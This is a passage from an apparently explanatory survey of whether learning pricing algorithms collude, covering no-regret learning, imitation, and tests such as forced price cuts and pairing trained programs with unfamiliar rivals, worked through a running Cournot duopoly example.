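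The alternating duopoly shows the difference. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to decide which firm makes 9 units and which makes 15. A firm that commits in advance to obeying earns 144 on average, and no fixed output would earn it more, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a firm told to make 9 knows that its rival was told to make 15, and it would earn more by making 10.5, so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium.

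Hartline shows that players have no external regret exactly when the record of their past play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and no swap regret exactly when it is a correlated equilibrium. In the proof, a mediator picks a past period at random and tells each player to repeat what it did then. A player would gain by ignoring this advice only if it had the corresponding kind of regret. The result concerns the whole record, so play itself may cycle forever.

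Programs with vanishing external regret are easy to build. One standard method, multiplicative weights, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the profit that action would have earned so far. To obtain vanishing swap regret, a designer can run one such learner for each action to find a better replacement for it. The program then sets its probabilities so that it uses each learner as often as it plays the corresponding action.

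These guarantees can take a long time to matter. Suppose the programs in the running duopoly choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 18, so profits lie between 0 and 324. At the collusive outcome, average regret is 20.25. Even if a program learns what every output would have earned, the bounds Hartline gives rule out average external regret this high only after about 3,000 periods, and average swap regret this high only after about 57,000. If the program sees only its own profit, the bound on external regret takes about 99,000 periods. These are worst-case limits, and a program may learn much faster. But two no-regret learners could in principle behave like a cartel for thousands of periods without violating their guarantees.

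### Quantity-setting firms reach the Nash price

In some Cournot markets, low external regret is enough to rule out collusion. Nadav and Piliouras proved in 2010 that no-regret learning leads to the Nash outcome when price falls linearly with output and costs are convex, meaning each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) calls this the closest earlier result to its own, and notes that without such restrictions a Cournot game may lack the structure that convergence proofs usually rely on.

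A short calculation shows why the result holds in the running duopoly. If a firm that made q units had made its Nash quantity of 12 instead, it would have gained

(q − 12) × (Q − 24)

where Q is joint output. Adding the two firms' gains gives (Q − 24)². Neither firm's external regret can be smaller than its total gain from switching to 12 throughout, so their combined external regret is at least the sum of (Q − 24)² over the run. If average regret shrinks to zero, joint output must be close to 24, and the price close to 16, in almost every period. The same argument works for any number of firms with equal constant costs, with their own Nash quantities in place of 12 and 24.

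The firms may still divide the 24 units unevenly, as in the alternating duopoly, where the price is 16 in every period but each firm's output keeps changing. Vanishing swap regret also rules out this uneven division, because the only correlated equilibrium in the running duopoly example is for each firm to produce 12 units.

This result doesn't contradict the collusive Cournot duopolies that Taywade and colleagues found, because their programs have no such guarantee. Epsilon-greedy programs with constant exploration keep losing money on random choices, and programs that discard quantities cannot return to them when those quantities become profitable. Hartline also proves that any program without randomness can have a large average regret forever in an unfavourable enough environment.

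### Price-setting firms can keep prices high without external regret

The guarantee is much weaker when firms set prices. Nadav and Piliouras found that firms without external regret can sustain profits above the competitive level in a Bertrand market, where the cheapest seller serves everyone. Nisan and Zerah prove a stronger result for a logit market in which buyers cannot leave. For any price, however high, there is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both firms always charge at least that much.

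Their construction uses only two prices. In a market with no costs and μ = 1, the Nash price is 2 and each firm earns 1 at Nash. If both firms charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth, each earns 2.63 per period on average, more than twice its Nash profit.

No fixed price would earn the firm more. Charging about 18.2 throughout would win almost all the customers whenever its rival charged 21, but almost none in the other seven periods, so its profit would average only 2.14. A price a little below 3 would win some customers in the seven ordinary periods but miss the high profit available in the eighth, averaging about 1.70. The firm's external regret is therefore negative, at −0.48 per period.

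Swap regret detects the arrangement, because replacing 21 with 18.2 and 3 with 2.56 would have raised average profit by 0.88 by letting the firm undercut by the right amount in both kinds of period. External regret does not detect it, because it compares the firm's profit only with what a single fixed price would have earned.

For every coarse correlated equilibrium, there are programs with vanishing external regret that end up playing it. One such program could follow a timetable of 3s and 21s and switch to an ordinary learning rule if its rival departed from the timetable. A program like this has to be designed deliberately, so the theorem shows what the guarantee permits, and ordinary learners may behave quite differently. Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret methods for a million periods in the market of Calvano and colleagues: multiplicative weights, and follow the perturbed leader,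 which adds random amounts to each action's past profit and picks the action with the highest total. In these runs, prices went to the Nash level.

### Programs that avoid dominated actions

To explain why standard methods behave so much better than the theorem requires, Nisan and Zerah look at how those methods treat empirically dominated actions. An action is empirically dominated if some other action would have earned more in almost every period so far. A domination-avoiding program learns to almost never play such actions.

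The two-price scheme works only if the programs break this rule. Charging 18.2 would have earned more than charging 21 in every period, yet both firms keep charging 21 an eighth of the time. A swap-regret minimizer cannot do this for long, because it would have earned more by replacing every 21 with 18.2. Swap-regret minimizers are therefore domination-avoiding, and so are multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader, and any program that plays its best response to the rival's past behaviour.

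When every firm uses a domination-avoiding program, bad actions disappear in stages. On the price grid of Calvano and colleagues, the highest price earns less than the one below it, whatever the rival charges. Once both programs have nearly stopped using the highest price, the next price down becomes the worst choice, and so on until only prices within two grid steps of Nash remain. The same process removes prices that are too low.

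Eliminating outputs step by step also works in the running duopoly. No firm can gain by making more than 18 units. A firm whose rival makes at most 18 should make at least 9. A firm whose rival makes at least 9 should make no more than 13.5, so its rival should make at least 11.25. Repeating these steps leaves only an output of 12, or outputs of 11, 12 and 13 if the firms must choose whole numbers.

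This argument fails with three firms. Outputs above 18 are still dominated, but two rivals could then make 36 units between them, leaving the third no reason to produce anything. Every output from 0 to 18 is a best response to some combination of rivals' outputs, so the elimination stops there. For larger Cournot markets, the proof based on regret is stronger than the one based on dominated actions.

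The theorem does not apply to the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues because these programs take future profits into account. They can learn that a price cut raises profit today but leads to a price war, and so keep a price that earns less now but more later, a trade that domination-avoiding learners never make. Memory alone would not be enough, since Nisan and Zerah prove that a program stays domination-avoiding if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of a finite number of past situations.

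Impatient programs can also end up with high prices if they misestimate the profits from their alternatives. Hartline attributes the high prices of some memoryless Q-learners to statistical mistakes, since they compare profits from different periods as if their rivals' prices had stayed the same.

### A no-regret learner facing an optimizer

These results on low prices assume that every firm uses a suitable program. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when only one does. One seller, the learner, adopts a no-regret program. The other, the optimizer, then picks the pricing strategy that earns it the most against that program. In the main version of the model, buyers always purchase from the cheaper seller, production costs nothing, and the highest possible price is 1. With a fine price grid, the Nash price is close to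 zero.

Even an optimizer that never reacts to anything can raise prices a great deal. Suppose it picks a price between 0 and 1 at random every period. The learner comes to charge about 0.5, its most profitable price, at which it sells half the time and makes 0.25 per period on average. The optimizer sells whenever its random price is lower, and makes 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

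The optimizer can do better with another random strategy. The optimizer never charges less than about 0.37, and for any price a between 0.37 and 1, the chance that it charges more than a is 0.37/a. The learner earns about 0.37 on average at every price in this range. With a slight adjustment, the optimizer can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then sells in the 37 percent of periods in which the optimizer charges 1, and the optimizer sells at lower prices the rest of the time. Each earns about 0.37 on average, and buyers pay about 0.74. These figures match those that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically for up to 200 possible prices.

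The proofs cover any no-regret learner and any optimizer that earns at least as much as random pricing, but the guaranteed amounts are tiny. For the random pricer, the proof guarantees an average profit of just under 0.01. The description "near-monopoly" therefore rests on the numerical results. The theorem shows that as the price grid becomes finer, prices stay above some fixed fraction of the maximum while the Nash price falls towards zero.

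If the learner minimizes swap regret, the pair of strategies is also close to an equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither seller could gain much in the long run by switching to any other program. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this result to challenge the view that high prices must come either from threats or from a failure to optimize. The learner would follow its rival's prices down, which arguably deters undercutting much as a threat would. But it would do so only because it learns from its profits, and nobody would need to program or intend a punishment.

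The learner in this market has almost no own-action regret. The optimizer's regret is about 0.6 per period, because undercutting the learner's actual prices in every period would have earned it nearly 1 instead of 0.37. Yet the optimizer has chosen the best available strategy. The learner would soon have responded to steady undercutting, so the optimizer could have earned the extra profit only for a short time.

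Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall if both sellers use mean-based learning algorithms, such as multiplicative weights. These algorithms rarely choose an action whose average past profit is clearly below the best. The proof's bound on the time this takes is of little practical use, since it exceeds 10^78 periods with 20 possible prices. The million-period simulations of Nisan and Zerah are better evidence that prices fall in a reasonable time under standard methods.

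How much an optimizer can raise prices also depends on how buyers respond. The logit version of the theorem requires buyers to be sufficiently sensitive to price differences. In Wu and Zeevi's duopoly, where a higher-priced seller loses customers only gradually, an optimizer facing a swap-regret learner would do best to charge 1.63. The learner would respond with 1.58, leaving both prices close to the Nash price of 1.56 and far below the collusive price of 2.08. In the running example of a Cournot duopoly, the optimizer would push the price down. It would make 18 units, the learner would settle on 9, and buyers would pay 13 instead of 16.

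## Interpreting outcomes more competitive than Nash

Suppose the two programs in the running duopoly settle at 15 units each. The price is 10 and the profit gain is −3. Each firm earns 90, but could earn 110.25 by cutting its output to 10.5 if its rival stayed at 15. Well-informed firms that cared only about their own profit would not stay at 15, so something must be keeping output high. The programs may be copying each other, or they may still be learning. The researcher may also have given them the wrong goal, or a set of quantities to choose from that is too high.

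### Copying the most profitable firm

At the Nash outcome each firm makes 12 units and earns 144. If one firm moves to 13, the price falls to 15. That firm now earns 143, which is 1 less than before, but its rival earns only 132. A rival that copies the higher earner will also move to 13, and both will then earn 130. The same process can repeat if one firm moves to 14.

| Both firms make | One firm tries | It earns | Its rival earns | Does the rival copy it? |
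|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 143 | 156 | No |
| 12 | 13 | 143 | 132 | Yes |
| 13 | 14 | 126 | 117 | Yes |
| 15 | 16 | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | Yes |
| 18 | 19 | −19 | −18 | No |
| 18 | 17 | 17 | 18 | No |

Both firms get the same margin on every unit, so the firm that produces more earns more when the price is above cost and loses more when the price is below cost. In this duopoly, the rival copies a trial output if and only if it is closer to 18 than the current output. The process can therefore stop only when each firm produces 18 units, which gives the Walrasian total of 36.

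Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that imitation leads to the Walrasian outcome in Cournot markets generally. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, restate the conditions. All firms sell the same product, have the same costs and choose from the same finite list of quantities, which includes the Walrasian one. Each firm observes every firm's latest output and profit and copies the output of the most profitable firm, breaking ties at random. With a small probability, it instead picks any quantity on the list. As that probability shrinks towards zero, the market spends almost all its time at the Walrasian outcome.

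Without random trials, firms that all made 12 units would copy 12 forever. In the running duopoly example, one trial is enough to move the firms closer to 18 units each, but moving them away from 18 takes two trials at once. When trials are rare, the market therefore returns to 18 far more easily than it leaves.

The result also depends on the firms having short memories. If they also remember the previous period, the highest profit they remember after the move to 13 is still the 144 that each earned at 12, so they go back to 12. They would likewise return to any equal output from 12 to 18 after any single trial, so imitators could settle anywhere between the Nash and Walrasian outputs.

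The assumption of equal costs matters even more. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that if one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, and the list of quantities is fine enough, the market will spend some of its time at every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. Suppose one firm's fixed costs in the running duopoly are 10 lower than its rival's. When it cuts output from 18 to 17, it earns 17 from sales plus its cost advantage of 10. This total of 27 exceeds its rival's 18, so the rival copies the cut. In whole-number steps, such cuts can bring both firms down to 13 units. In half-unit steps, they can reach 8, which is below the cartel's output.

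Copying also lowers prices in markets where firms set prices, though not all the way to cost. In the logit market, the firm with the highest value of (p − c)e^(−p/μ) earns the most, whatever its rivals charge. This value peaks at p = c + μ, which is 1.25 in the standard market, below the Nash price of 1.473 but well above the cost of 1. On the fifteen-price grid of Calvano and colleagues, imitators would end up at the lowest price, 1.428.

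### Learning from one's own results or from others'

Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, compared two versions of a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a pool of candidate rules, copies the more successful ones into the next pool, and adds random changes. In the social version, all firms shared one pool, so successful rules spread from firm to firm. In the individual version, each firm had its own pool and learned only from its own results. Social learning led to the Walrasian outcome and individual learning to the Nash outcome.

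The move from 12 to 13 units shows why. A firm that compares its profit with its own past profit goes back to 12, because 143 is less than 144, while a firm that compares its profit with its rival's stays at 13, because 143 is more than 132. Economists call the second response the spite effect, a term from biology for behaviour that harms an animal but harms others more.

Later work confirmed the result for social learning but questioned the one for individual learning. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) doubted that individual learners reach Nash in general and traced Vriend's result to details of the algorithm and the firms' costs. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007) tried to settle the dispute in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*. They concluded in the later journal version that individual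 learners can reach Nash if their interactions let them discover that the price falls as they produce more.

A program can fail to account for its own effect on the price if it scores untried quantities at the last observed price. At the Nash outcome the price is 16 and the margin is 12 per unit, so such a program would calculate that 13 units would have earned 156. They would have earned only 143, because producing 13 units would have lowered the price to 15. The program would keep increasing output until the price fell to cost, without using any information about rivals' profits.

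Individual learning can also lead to collusion. *Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998) studies firms that keep changing output in the same direction as long as their profits rise. If both firms in the running duopoly happen to cut output from 12 to 11, each earns 154 instead of 144, so both keep cutting until they reach 9. We therefore can't predict where a program will settle just from knowing that it learns only from its own profits.

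### What people do when they can see their rivals' profits

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997, journal version 1999), Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested experimentally how information affects competition. They put 120 people into groups of four for 40 periods and gave the groups different information. The price was 100 minus joint output, each unit cost 1, and each person could make up to 100 units. The benchmarks for joint output were 49.5 (collusive), 79.2 (Nash) and 99 (Walrasian).

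| Knowledge of demand and costs | Feedback about rivals | Joint output, last 35 periods | Joint output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Total output only | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Full | Each firm's output and profit | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| Partial | Each firm's output and profit | 105.1 | 96.4 |
| None | None | 102.1 | 93.6 |
| None | Each firm's output and profit | 146.7 | 138.9 |

Showing people their rivals' individual results raised output, whether or not they knew the market. Knowing more about the market lowered output, and no group managed to collude.

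The groups with partial knowledge came close to the Walrasian output of 99, as imitation predicts. But the groups with no information produced almost as much, although they had nobody to copy. They had started with very high quantities and were still reducing them. Imitation doesn't explain the last row either. Those groups lost money in nearly every period, and when the price is below cost, the smallest producer loses least, so imitators should cut back. Huck and colleagues suspect that some of these people did not understand the situation.

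Apesteguia and colleagues later tested whether unequal costs weaken competition among people, as their theory predicts. Groups of three played for 60 periods, choosing outputs between 20 and 40, where the Nash output was 30 and the Walrasian output was 40. In some groups one player received a bonus of 50 per period, equivalent to lower fixed costs. In computer simulations of imitators, this bonus raised profits from sales by more than a third. Among people it made no significant difference, with output averaging 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it. The most common choice in both cases was 40. Random choices would have averaged about 30, so the range of quantities does not explain the high output.

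Some experiments do not find that people imitate. In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003) tried to make copying as easy as possible by marking the most profitable output with asterisks. In their harder treatments, players also had only one minute to decide and received the market data in an inconvenient form. These players still did not imitate more than players who had a clear profit table and unlimited time. The number of firms may also matter. *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* (2024) reports that a predicted effect of feedback appeared in games with three and four players but not with two.

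### When to measure

Most of these experiments ended within 60 periods. Friedman and colleagues, whose subjects also saw every firm's output and profit, ran theirs for 1,200 periods. They assigned 72 people to markets with two or three firms and gave them new rivals after every 400 periods. The table shows median output per firm.

| Periods | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
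| 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Collusive benchmark | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nash benchmark | 3 | 2.67 |
| Walrasian benchmark | 6 | 4 |

A researcher who stopped after 50 periods would have missed the duopolies' later collusion. The three-firm markets took longer to change, with output still slightly above the Nash level in periods 401 to 800 and below it only in the last 400. The number of periods mattered more than the time people had to think. The first 50 periods took less than four minutes, yet output resembled that in older experiments where 50 periods took over an hour.

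The subjects had changed how they responded to each other. In the first 50 periods, duopolists moved about 60 percent of the way towards a rival that produced more, but hardly at all towards one that produced less. By the last 50 periods, they also moved about a third of the way towards a rival that produced less. Responding in both directions let them punish a rival for producing more and reward it for producing less.

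This weakens a policy suggestion that Huck and colleagues drew from their 40-period markets, that authorities should want firms to know their rivals' outputs and profits. In the markets that Friedman and colleagues studied, the same information first increased competition and then helped firms collude. But a program that can only copy the highest earner will never learn to do anything else, so this result doesn't mean that every competitive market of programs will eventually become collusive.

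Some simulated markets move toward the Walrasian outcome over time. *Evolution of Conjectures in Cournot Oligopoly* (Thijssen, 2002) models firms that copy the most profitable rival's belief about how others will react, rather than its output. Over 150 periods, joint output clustered around the cartel, Nash and Walrasian levels, and the Walrasian level became more common later. One run stayed near the cartel price for the first half and near the Walrasian price for the second.

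A flat stretch of output is therefore weak evidence that learning has finished, so it is worth continuing at least a few runs for many times as long as the market took to settle.

Short windows can also mislead when a market is already collusive. In the last 400 periods of the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, duopolies colluded for an average of 174 periods at a time. When a firm deviated, collusion broke down for about 14 periods, nearly always including a phase in which both firms earned less than at Nash. A ten-period sample from that phase would look highly competitive, even though the low profits were a punishment that helped sustain collusion.

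### Goals, cycles and unfinished learning

A program rewarded for beating its rival will overproduce even if it never copies anyone. Suppose each firm's reward in the running duopoly is its own profit minus its rival's. For firm 1 this works out at

(36q1 − q1²) − (36q2 − q2²)

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is largest when it produces 18 units, so it should produce 18 whatever its rival does. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend ran a session that paid only the more profitable firm in each duopoly, and every player chose the Walrasian output in the last two periods. The reward function is therefore one of the first things to check when an outcome is more competitive than Nash.

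Firms that pursue their own profit can also produce more than the Nash output. Suppose the four firms in the running market all choose their best response to what the others made last period. If no firm produced anything, each now makes 18 units, for a total of 72. The best response to three rivals making 54 between them is to make nothing, so all four stop, and then they all return to 18. Output averages 36, exactly the Walrasian level, but it is never 36 in any period, and the firms lose 144 per period on average. Huck and colleagues show that the cycling stops if each firm can change its output only some of the time. In their four-firm market, firms that could change output in two periods out of three came within 1 percent of Nash after about 27 periods on average.

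Exploration also raises output when the randomly chosen quantities are larger on average than the quantity a program has learned. This may partly explain why the 100-firm bandit market of Taywade and colleagues ended up slightly above the Walrasian output. Measuring the quantities that programs choose once exploration stops removes this effect.

Programs that have barely learned produce amounts close to the average of the quantities they can choose from. Two such firms choosing between 0 and 40 units would together make about 40, more than the Walrasian 36. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend limited outputs to between 8 and 32 so that random choices would not resemble their Walrasian output of 30. To check for this problem, a researcher can also start some runs with low quantities and others with high ones. If only the high starts end above Nash, the programs probably haven't finished learning. If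 both do, and a narrower range of quantities gives the same result, copying or the reward is a more likely cause.

### How the Nash and Walrasian outcomes merge

All of these tests need a visible gap between Nash and Walras, and the gap narrows as firms are added. Nash output is n(v − c)/((n + 1)w) and Walrasian output is (v − c)/w, so the difference is

(v − c) / ((n + 1)w)

or one part in n + 1 of the Walrasian output. In the running market:

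| Firms | Nash output | Gap to Walrasian output of 36 | Nash price | Joint profit at Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 16.00 | 288 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 7.2 | 11.20 | 207 |
| 10 | 32.7 | 3.3 | 7.27 | 107 |
| 20 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 5.71 | 59 |
| 50 | 35.3 | 0.7 | 4.71 | 25 |
| 100 | 35.6 | 0.4 | 4.36 | 13 |

With 20 firms, a 5 percent error in estimating the Walrasian output is larger than the gap between the Nash and Walrasian outputs. With 50 firms that can make only whole units, joint outputs of 35 and 36 are both Nash equilibria, and 36 is also the Walrasian output. We therefore can't tell from the label "Walrasian" whether the firms in such a market imitate each other or respond optimally to each other's output.

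The distinction hardly matters to buyers by then, since the price is close to cost either way, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know how the same program would behave in a smaller market. The best check is to run it with two or three firms. In the duopoly in the running example, imitators would still make about 36 units, while firms that had learned their best responses would make 24.

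## Testing whether high profits come from collusion

When the two programs in the running duopoly example settle on 21 units, they capture three quarters of the extra profit that a cartel would earn. Each may be holding output down because the other would retaliate against an increase, or neither may have learned that an increase is profitable. Profit gain and regret can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to examine the strategies the programs have learned.

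The dispute goes back to Waltman and Kaymak, who described the restricted output of their Q-learning firms as collusion. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reports that Waltman and Kaymak varied the number of firms, the discount factor and the programs' memory, and that average profits were between the Nash and cartel levels in every setting.

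Calvano and colleagues objected that output fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory, conditions under which punishment could not have worked. Suppose each firm in the running duopoly makes 10.5 units and earns 157.5. Either could earn 162.6 by making 12.75 if the other stayed at 10.5. If switching can't lead to a later loss, staying at 10.5 is a mistake.

Calvano and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, in which collusion requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. They argue that the difference matters in practice because firms would soon drop a program that badly fails to maximize profit.

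### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs with one period of memory set prices in the standard logit market. They tried 100 learning rates and 100 speeds at which random exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session normally ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 possible situations for 100,000 periods. Average profit gains ranged from 70 to 90 percent.

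The researchers looked more closely at sessions with a learning rate of 0.15 and an exploration schedule that tried each table entry about 20 times at random. The average profit gain was 85 percent. In 64 percent of sessions, both firms settled on constant prices, though often different ones. In the rest, prices cycled. The researchers then tested whether the programs' strategies could explain these profits.

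### Best response to the rival's learned strategy

After learning ends, a researcher can freeze one program's strategy and calculate the most profitable way to play against it, taking its reactions into account. If each program already plays the most profitable strategy against the other, they are in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If their prices are not also a one-shot equilibrium, at least one firm could earn more in the current period by changing its price. If the change would not raise its profit overall, its rival's later response must cancel the immediate gain.

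Both programs passed this test in 50.5 percent of the sessions at the chosen setting, and the average loss from not best-responding was 0.2 percent. The sessions that passed had an average profit gain of 85.4 percent, almost the same as the average for all sessions, so the high profits did not depend on poor optimization. These figures cover only the situations that arose once prices had settled. Across all 225 situations, the average loss was 1.8 percent, and the programs very rarely played best responses in every one.

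Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got a very different result. They calculated each program's best complete plan against a rival whose strategy was held fixed, and found that switching to it would raise the program's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both programs were already playing their best response in only one pair.

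They attribute the difference to the alternatives each study considered. They think the 2020 paper tested whether a program could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its learned strategy, whereas a complete plan can keep deviating. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading because finding the best action in every later situation is not a linear problem.

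An example in the running duopoly shows how both answers can be right. Suppose both firms make 9 units. If firm 1 makes any other quantity, firm 2 makes 11 units for one period and then returns to 9. Firm 1 has rarely faced this response and has wrongly learned to make 17 units when it does.

If firm 1 cheats once by making 13.5 units, it earns 20.25 more in that period but 136 instead of 162 in the next. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses about 4.5 overall. But if it made 13.5 units whenever firm 2 made 9, and 12.5 whenever firm 2 made 11, it would earn 169.25 on average, 4.5 percent more than by cooperating. A test that lets firm 1 deviate only once would not detect this more profitable strategy.

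Training may explain part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main group for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gain is far above 0.2 percent. Running the complete-plan test on many more pairs trained by the original rule would show how often such pairs reach an equilibrium.

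### Removing memory or patience

Punishment requires memory and some concern for the future, so a researcher can remove either one and see whether the high profits persist. If they do, they cannot come from punishment, which is why Waltman and Kaymak's results raised doubts. Profits fell close to the Nash level under this test in the 2020 experiment.

This fall is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks. Without memory, a program has 15 table entries to learn instead of 3,375, so with the same amount of exploration it tries each one 225 times as often. It may charge less because it has learned better, which we would also expect if the original high prices were a mistake.

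Changing the discount factor δ also affects learning. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell as they lowered δ to 0.35, then rose slightly as they lowered it further. They suggest that the rise occurred because the weight of new profits relative to old estimates is roughly α(1 − δ). With a learning rate α of 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 when δ is 0.95 and 0.15 when δ is 0. The most impatient programs therefore overwrite their estimates twenty times as fast and may forget useful experience.

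### Forcing a price cut

In the best-known test, the researcher waits until prices have settled, freezes both programs' strategies, and makes one program cut its price for a single period. When Calvano and colleagues did this to programs that were each charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 percent in the next period, however large the first cut had been. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. More than 95 percent of the cuts were unprofitable, and the program that made the cut lost an average of 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

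After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting is hard to explain as prices mechanically returning to a resting point but makes sense as punishment.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern. For example, in the duopoly where firm 1 wrongly makes 17 units, the price falls from 22 to 17.5 after firm 1 cheats, then to 12, and then returns to 22. The single deviation is unprofitable, but firm 1 could still profit by cheating repeatedly.

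Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the original pattern, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of their pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the cartel level. The rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found that price rises set off price wars in this market. A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more.

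The return to high prices may also be less informative than it seems. When both strategies are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final price pair or cycle, so prices had to return there after any disturbance. Even programs with randomly filled tables returned in 70 percent of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained programs.

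None of this rules out collusion, because a genuine punishment scheme can behave in the same way. Suppose both firms in the duopoly example make 9 units if last period they both made 9 or both made 15, and otherwise both make 15. A firm that deviates from 9 gains at most 20.25, then earns 90 instead of 162 in the next period, so neither firm wants to deviate if the discount factor is 0.95. A firm that helps its rival by cutting output to 8 sets off the same punishment, and both firms return to 9 units from any starting point.

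A forced price cut can therefore show that one way of cheating fails against a particular rival. Showing that the rival's response deters cheating in general requires checking every possible deviation, as the complete-plan test does.

### Pairing programs with unfamiliar opponents

A researcher can also pair programs that trained with different partners. When Calvano and colleagues did this with exploration switched off but learning still on, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then rose again and settled somewhat below 85 percent in less than a tenth of the original training time.

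Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also switched learning off and paired the trained programs with new partners. Across 2,000 new pairings, the average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The researchers also matched trained programs with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a high price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut this opponent and permanently lost its cooperation.

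They conclude that high prices in this market are a convention the two programs share, not a strategy that either has on its own. The evidence for this is strong, but such a convention can still be collusive. Suppose one pair in the running duopoly example follows the punishment rule with 15 units, and another pair follows the same rule with 13. Within each pair, both firms make the cartel output of 9 units and neither can gain by cheating. If a firm from one pair is then matched with a firm from the other and anything disturbs their output, one will make 13 units and the other 15 in every later period, because neither ever sees the signal to return to 9. The price is then 12, below the Nash price of 16.

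High prices that persist when pricing programs are paired with new rivals do not prove collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found such prices even when each program could see only its own last price. A program that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to a price cut, so punishment does not explain these prices.

### Running another algorithm in the same market

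Another test changes the software but keeps costs and demand the same. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, compares four bandit methods in five duopolies. Two of them, epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bounds, appeared in earlier sections. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each price's profit from the program's current probability distribution and picks the price with the highest estimate. Exp3 is a relative of multiplicative weights for programs whose only feedback is their own profit.

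The researchers ran each combination ten times for 250,000 periods. Prices stayed well above the Nash level only when both sellers used upper confidence bounds, and even then results varied widely between runs. When the two sellers used different programs, prices were close to the Nash level, and only slightly higher when one used upper confidence bounds and the other epsilon-greedy. With more than three sellers, prices were much lower even when all used upper confidence bounds.

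The results show that high prices in these markets depend on the software. They don't show whether a matched pair colludes, since a colluding program would also lose its high profits if its partner did not cooperate. We know from the design that the pairs here don't collude, because none of the four methods takes a rival's last price into account, so none can punish a price cut.

A smaller change to the software can reveal more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted Q-learners update their estimates each period for every price, based on what it would have earned, instead of only for the price they had just charged. Prices then became competitive. The programs still had the same goal, so their earlier high prices must have come from what they had failed to learn.

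Den Boer and colleagues add that firms may have little reason to choose Q-learning. They report in the published version of *Artificial Collusion* that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning, and that Q-learning learns collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firms' profits. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the speed problem and suggested that firms could train their programs in simulations first, but the pairing results show that this training may not carry over to a real rival.

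### How mistaken learning keeps prices high

*Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Asker and colleagues, accepts that some high prices are mistakes. It calls collusion genuine when punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) examines when each kind arises, and finds that programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

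They argue that much depends on whether programs explore randomly or mechanically. A program explores mechanically if it starts with unrealistically high estimates for every action. Each trial lowers the estimate for the action it took, so it moves on to one it has not yet tried.

Suppose two identical programs in the running duopoly have no memory of their rival's output and start by estimating a profit of 400 for every quantity. They try the quantities in the same order, replacing each estimate with the profit they earn. Both therefore produce 9 units and earn 162 each, then both produce 12 and earn 144 each. Like the identical upper-confidence-bounds programs described earlier, neither gets data on what it would earn by producing a different quantity from its rival, so both settle on the cartel output of 9.

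In one of their 2020 checks, Calvano and colleagues gave the programs high starting estimates and turned off random exploration. The programs earned close to full cartel profits, which the paper describes as learning to collude. They did have memory, but given the later distinction, their profits alone do not show that the collusion was genuine.

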